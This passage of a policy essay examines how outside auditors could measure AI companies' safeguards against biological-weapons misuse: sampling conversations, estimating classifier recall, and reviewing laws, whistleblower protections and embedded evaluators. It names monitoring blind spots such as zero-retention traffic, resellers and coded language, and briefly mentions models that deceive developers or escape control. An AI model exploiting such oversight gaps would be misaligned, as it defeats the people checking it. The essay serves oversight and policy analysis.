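The company also hands over a dated list of every change to its safeguards and every outage. Anthropic changed Fable's biology filter more than once in 2026, so a single recall figure for the year would average the results of several different filters. Even an outage of a few hours could matter if somebody noticed it and used it to seek help with a biological weapon.

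The auditor, not the company, then writes the public summary. It gives the totals with their margins of error, the definition used to calculate the totals, and the share of traffic the auditor could not see.

### What reading 25,000 conversations can establish

Suppose a service stores 100 million conversations in a year and its classifier gives each one a risk score. Dangerous conversations are so rare that biologists reading a purely random sample would spend nearly all their time on harmless ones. The auditor can use stratified sampling, dividing the conversations into groups by risk score and reading a much larger share of the riskier group.

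| Group | Conversations | Read by the biologists | Dangerous ones found | Estimated total | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The highest risk scores | 100,000 | 5,000 | 10 | 200 | About 100 to 370 |
| Everything else | 99.9 million | 20,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 to about 15,000 |

In the high-risk group, 10 out of 5,000 is 0.2 per cent, or about 200 of the 100,000 conversations. In the other group, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 20,000, or about 15,000 in 99.9 million. So there were probably between 100 and a little over 15,000 dangerous conversations. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from conversations that the classifier labelled safe.

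This greatly affects recall. Suppose the safeguards stopped 8 of the 10 dangerous conversations that the biologists found, which implies about 160 of the estimated 200. Recall was about 80 per cent if there were no other dangerous conversations, but about 1 per cent if there were 15,000 others that all got answers because their scores were low. Even the 80 per cent is uncertain, because 8 out of 10 is compatible with anything from 44 to 97 per cent.

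The reading is feasible. Each biologist would need about 580 hours, or 15 weeks, at five minutes for each high-risk conversation and half a minute for each of the others, most of which will be about recipes or homework. Lowering the limit from 15,000 to 1,000 would be much harder. Each biologist would have to read 300,000 low-scoring conversations in total and find nothing, which would take about 2,300 more hours.

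The auditor could get a more useful result by sorting the conversations by subject. Suppose a simple search shows that 2 million of the low-scoring conversations mention biology. If the biologists read 18,000 of these and find nothing dangerous, the limit on dangerous conversations in that group is about 330. They would have time to read only 2,000 of the other 97.9 million, so the limit for those is nearly 150,000. But the auditor can reasonably argue that few people plan work on a virus without mentioning biology. That judgement about user behaviour would be wrong for anyone using coded language, so the auditor should publish both limits and say which one depends on it.

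An audit can give fairly precise figures for false alarms and for how long bans take. With a larger sample of the high-risk group, it could do the same for how often the model answered dangerous requests in that group. Testers can use planted accounts to measure the share of attacks that get caught, but only for the kinds of attack they think of. Neither method gives a useful upper limit on the number of well-disguised attempts, and logs can't show what users did with the answers afterward.

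### What the auditor would still not see

An auditor can't sample conversations that the company never stored. If 20 per cent of a service's traffic had zero data retention, every total would apply only to the other 80 per cent, and the missing part might well be more dangerous. Nobody can count the real attempts in that missing traffic, but the auditor can still test the classifier on it. Testers can use planted accounts to send requests through the zero-retention service and keep their own record of the responses.

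Resellers also hide users. Dozens of customers may appear in the log as one account, so the auditor can't easily tell which messages belong to the same project. Developers also sell access to their models through cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which may keep those customers' records themselves. An auditor whose contract was only with the developer would have no right to see those records.

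Privacy is a legitimate concern, even if it can also be an excuse for secrecy. In the example, the biologists read 24,990 harmless conversations to find 10 dangerous ones. The harmless ones could include medical symptoms, legal troubles and unpublished research from people who never expected a stranger to read them. Software can remove names and addresses first, but a virologist may still recognise a colleague's project from the science.

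Few people could check the records. A reviewer would need to know enough virology or toxicology to spot a disguised project, and have no stake in the company. Comparing cases with intelligence on state weapons programmes would also require a security clearance. Many obvious candidates, such as Kevin Esvelt, Gigi Gronvall and the staff of SecureBio, have already worked with the developers.

### What the laws reach in December 2026

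Laws on advanced AI mostly require companies to write, publish and follow safety plans. The table shows whether each law also covers data on how well safeguards against misuse work.

| Law | Timing | What it requires | Does it reach performance data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Risk assessment, testing, safeguards and reports of serious incidents | Yes, if the regulator asks for the data |
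| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A published safety framework, reports on new models and incident reports | Only in summaries that the company writes |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Only in summaries that the company writes |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from January 2027, audits from January 2028 | Much the same, with a yearly outside audit | Partly, depending on what the company has promised |
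| California SB 813 | The state has until January 2028 to set criteria | A state scheme to designate expert auditors | No, because developers need not use them |
| California AB 1405 | Registration from January 2029 | A public register of AI auditors and rules on their conduct | No, because it regulates the auditors |

The EU has the clearest power to obtain the records. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The code of practice, which explains how developers of the most capable models can comply, lists biological weapons among the risks they must assess. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it, but Meta refused. The Act doesn't oblige the Commission to ask for a sample of blocked and unblocked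 conversations, and if it did ask, the public might never see the result.

The California, New York and Illinois laws are very similar except for the Illinois audits, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says New York and California require identical frameworks and reports. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how involved outside evaluators were. A company could apparently do all this without calculating how many dangerous biology requests its classifier misses.

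New York might ask for more later. Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the law gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Californian cities can't ask for more, because the California Legislature barred them from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

Illinois goes furthest by requiring a yearly audit, which McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) describes as the first requirement of its kind. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audit applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The auditor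 checks whether the company has complied with the section on safety frameworks and may see everything "reasonably necessary" for that. The company can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict notes and copies.

The company writes its own framework, which determines whether such an auditor ever opens the logs. If the company promises that its classifiers will catch 90 per cent of dangerous test requests, the auditor has to check that figure, but if it promises only "appropriate monitoring", the auditor can confirm that monitoring exists without measuring how well it works. A cautious company therefore has a reason to promise little. The text also requires the auditor to have worked with experts in the safety of advanced models, but does not require work with a biologist.

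Another clause in the Illinois text might do more to keep public claims about blocking accurate. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that announced a block after its model had answered questions for weeks could in principle face a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million if it had broken the law before. The state would first have to show that the risk was catastrophic, which the text defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Many of the poison questions that The Wall Street Journal reported would fall outside that definition.

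California has instead started to regulate the auditors. *SB 813* (2026), as posted on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy, requires a state agency to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" by 2028, but explicitly doesn't require developers to hire one. Senator McNerney's office, which wrote the bill, calls the scheme voluntary. Developers have some incentive to volunteer because they can cite an audit if someone sues over harm from their AI, although the audit doesn't settle the case.

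According to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who conducts an AI audit to meet state law will have to register starting in 2029, and the public will be able to report misconduct by registered auditors. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them only from seeking or accepting one during the audit.

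### Redactions, incidents and the police

Illinois lets companies redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted versions for five years. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, but the company sends the state only a redacted copy of the audit report. A company might therefore try to withhold its error rates from the state as trade secrets.

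The incident reports would not have covered any of Anthropic's five cases. In the Illinois text, a "critical safety incident" requires either actual harm, such as deaths from a biological weapon, or a model that deceives its own developer in a dangerous way. Weeks of help to a scientist working with a dangerous virus would not count unless serious harm followed. The EU's definition of a serious incident also depends on harm.

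When an incident does qualify, New York and Illinois allow 72 hours for the report and California allows 15 days. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, a New York report contains the date, the reasons the event qualifies, whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. That is too little information to assess a classifier. Illinois also exempts the reports from freedom-of-information requests, and the public will get only anonymised totals, starting in 2029.

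None of these state laws requires a company to tell the police about a dangerous user. Illinois does require a developer to alert an authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The ChatGPT user who reportedly asked about ricin and mentioned killing their parents would not trigger this rule, because it applies only once there has been an incident. OpenAI decides under its own policy whether to report such a user. By contrast, American online services must report any child sexual abuse material they find.

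The EU comes closer with Article 18 of its Digital Services Act, which requires hosting services to inform the authorities when they learn of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety. But lawyers can still argue about whether a chatbot is a hosting service.

A legal duty to report would have to cover only threats that a trained reviewer had found credible. If a company had to report every conversation its classifier flagged, the hypothetical service with 50,000 false alarms would overwhelm the police with reports about students and vaccine researchers. The narrower duty would produce far fewer reports, and an auditor could use the logs to check whether the company had complied.

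### Employees who speak up

So far the public has learned more about OpenAI's biology problems from its employees than from any regulator. California now protects some of those employees. *California governor signs landmark AI safety law* (Nolan, 2025) reports that SB 53 protects whistleblowers and requires major AI companies to disclose their safety protocols. New York's final law has neither whistleblower protections nor audit requirements, although earlier drafts had both, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

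The Illinois text protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. They may go to state or federal authorities, or to managers who can investigate, if they have reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The section doesn't mention journalists, so someone who talked to a reporter, as the Journal's sources did, could not rely on it.

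Employees also need to be able to talk to auditors. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which appears to be a repost of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the dispute may well make other employees say less to evaluators.

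### Evaluators inside the companies

For now, most outside access is voluntary. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as an employee, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. On 29 September, both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

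Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for such access. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its model. Testing the finished model can't reveal, for example, whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Apollo is mainly worried about AI systems that escape control, but the point also applies to a scientist whose requests reach Claude through a service that keeps no records.

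Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its own risk assessments. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says the six researchers got company laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications. It can ask METR to remove only a few kinds of information, including customer data, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

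Conversations with Claude presumably count as customer data, so Anthropic could stop METR from quoting them. METR could probably publish a recall figure or a count of users who got help before being banned, because neither would identify any customer.

METR specialises in the abilities and behaviour of AI systems, though, not virology. SecureBio has the biologists, but UA.News reports that it is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of evaluator, where organisations carry out narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish. Anthropic has therefore given the widest access and the most freedom to METR, which has less of the expertise needed to judge biology safeguards. Anthropic could fix this by letting SecureBio's biologists join METR's team for one project.

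OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for four outside groups: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their access to unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. The groups will study whether OpenAI's models behave as intended and whether its monitoring would detect it if they didn't. The article mentions no review of how OpenAI handles users who seek help with biological weapons.

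The access is also narrower than an employee's. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access", according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but argues the arrangement falls short of what Altman promised. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly what limited its work. An auditor of biology safeguards would need the same right, because readers can't interpret a finding of no problems unless they know which records the auditor didn't see.

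Government institutes could also check a company's records. The UK AI Security Institute already tests several companies' safeguards with their cooperation, and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024 to test their models. Bettelheim and Owens describe the American system as one of voluntary consultations. These arrangements cover the models, and neither institute appears to have announced an audit of real conversations. An institute could supply staff with security clearances and would not depend on a company's fees. But many users would object more strongly to a government official reading their chats than to a biologist the company had hired.

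### When the company chooses and pays

An auditor who depends on a company for next year's contract has a reason to go easy on it. Most of the new rules address the crudest form of this conflict of interest. Illinois bars the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and both Illinois and SB 813 forbid fees that depend on the audit's result. But the company still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one next year.

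An evaluator's business ties to a developer can also make its independence hard to judge. Anthropic pays Accenture, the first embedded evaluator it named, for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025. It cites an open letter in which evaluators argued against having any other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. Outsiders can't easily tell how much Accenture depends on the joint business, which a critical report might put at risk. Anthropic has also discussed trials with non-profits that would use their own money, which would avoid this financial dependence.

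A field experiment suggests that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked strongly affects whether they report accurately. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan studied pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, each factory hired its own auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. In that group, false reports fell sharply and the factories polluted less.

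AI companies could similarly pay into a fund that a state agency would use to hire and assign auditors. This would be harder than in Gujarat, because there are only a few developers and perhaps a few dozen suitable biologists. Rechecking the auditors' work would be fairly easy, because a second team could relabel a tenth of the conversations without seeing the first team's labels.

### Should the law require an audit?

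Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, gave Anthropic credit for catching its five cases and publishing them. But according to Gounder, he also said that these efforts were voluntary and that no US government policy requires anyone to assess advanced AI models for serious biological risks. She adds that no US law required Anthropic to build the classifier or publish its findings. Common Dreams quotes Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, complaining that the country is "counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction".

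Inglesby's criticism of federal policy is right, and the Illinois audits won't begin until 2028. But even if Congress required the review he wants of what models can do before release, it would not show how well the safeguards work afterwards. A law meant to cover that would have to mention logs, samples and error rates.

Opponents of mandates have a serious argument that audits could be required too early. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, said at a panel in December that lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit would measure and against which standards. If a state requires audits before anyone knows how to do them well, companies may get certificates that mean little but reassure people who should stay worried. A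 legal test can become outdated, or lead developers to improve their scores on it at the expense of safety. Each audit also gives a few more people access to dangerous material.

These are good reasons to start with a trial and to write the measures into rules that a regulator can update, but they don't show that audits should stay voluntary permanently. Somebody could already define how to measure the share of planted requests a company catches, its false-positive rate and its time to a ban. Companies have little reason to agree on common definitions while nobody requires the figures.

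Schruers also warns that differing state rules are expensive, especially for small firms. His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI. The complaint is weak against the Illinois audits because they apply only to very large developers and no other state requires a conflicting audit.

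Congress could still change this. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas, including third-party auditing. In November one of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed letting states keep laws that are more protective than the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her new version would also widen incident reporting and add audits. The reported audits would examine AI systems that help build their successors, not safeguards against people who want a weapon. None of the speakers on Schruers's panel expected Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law soon.
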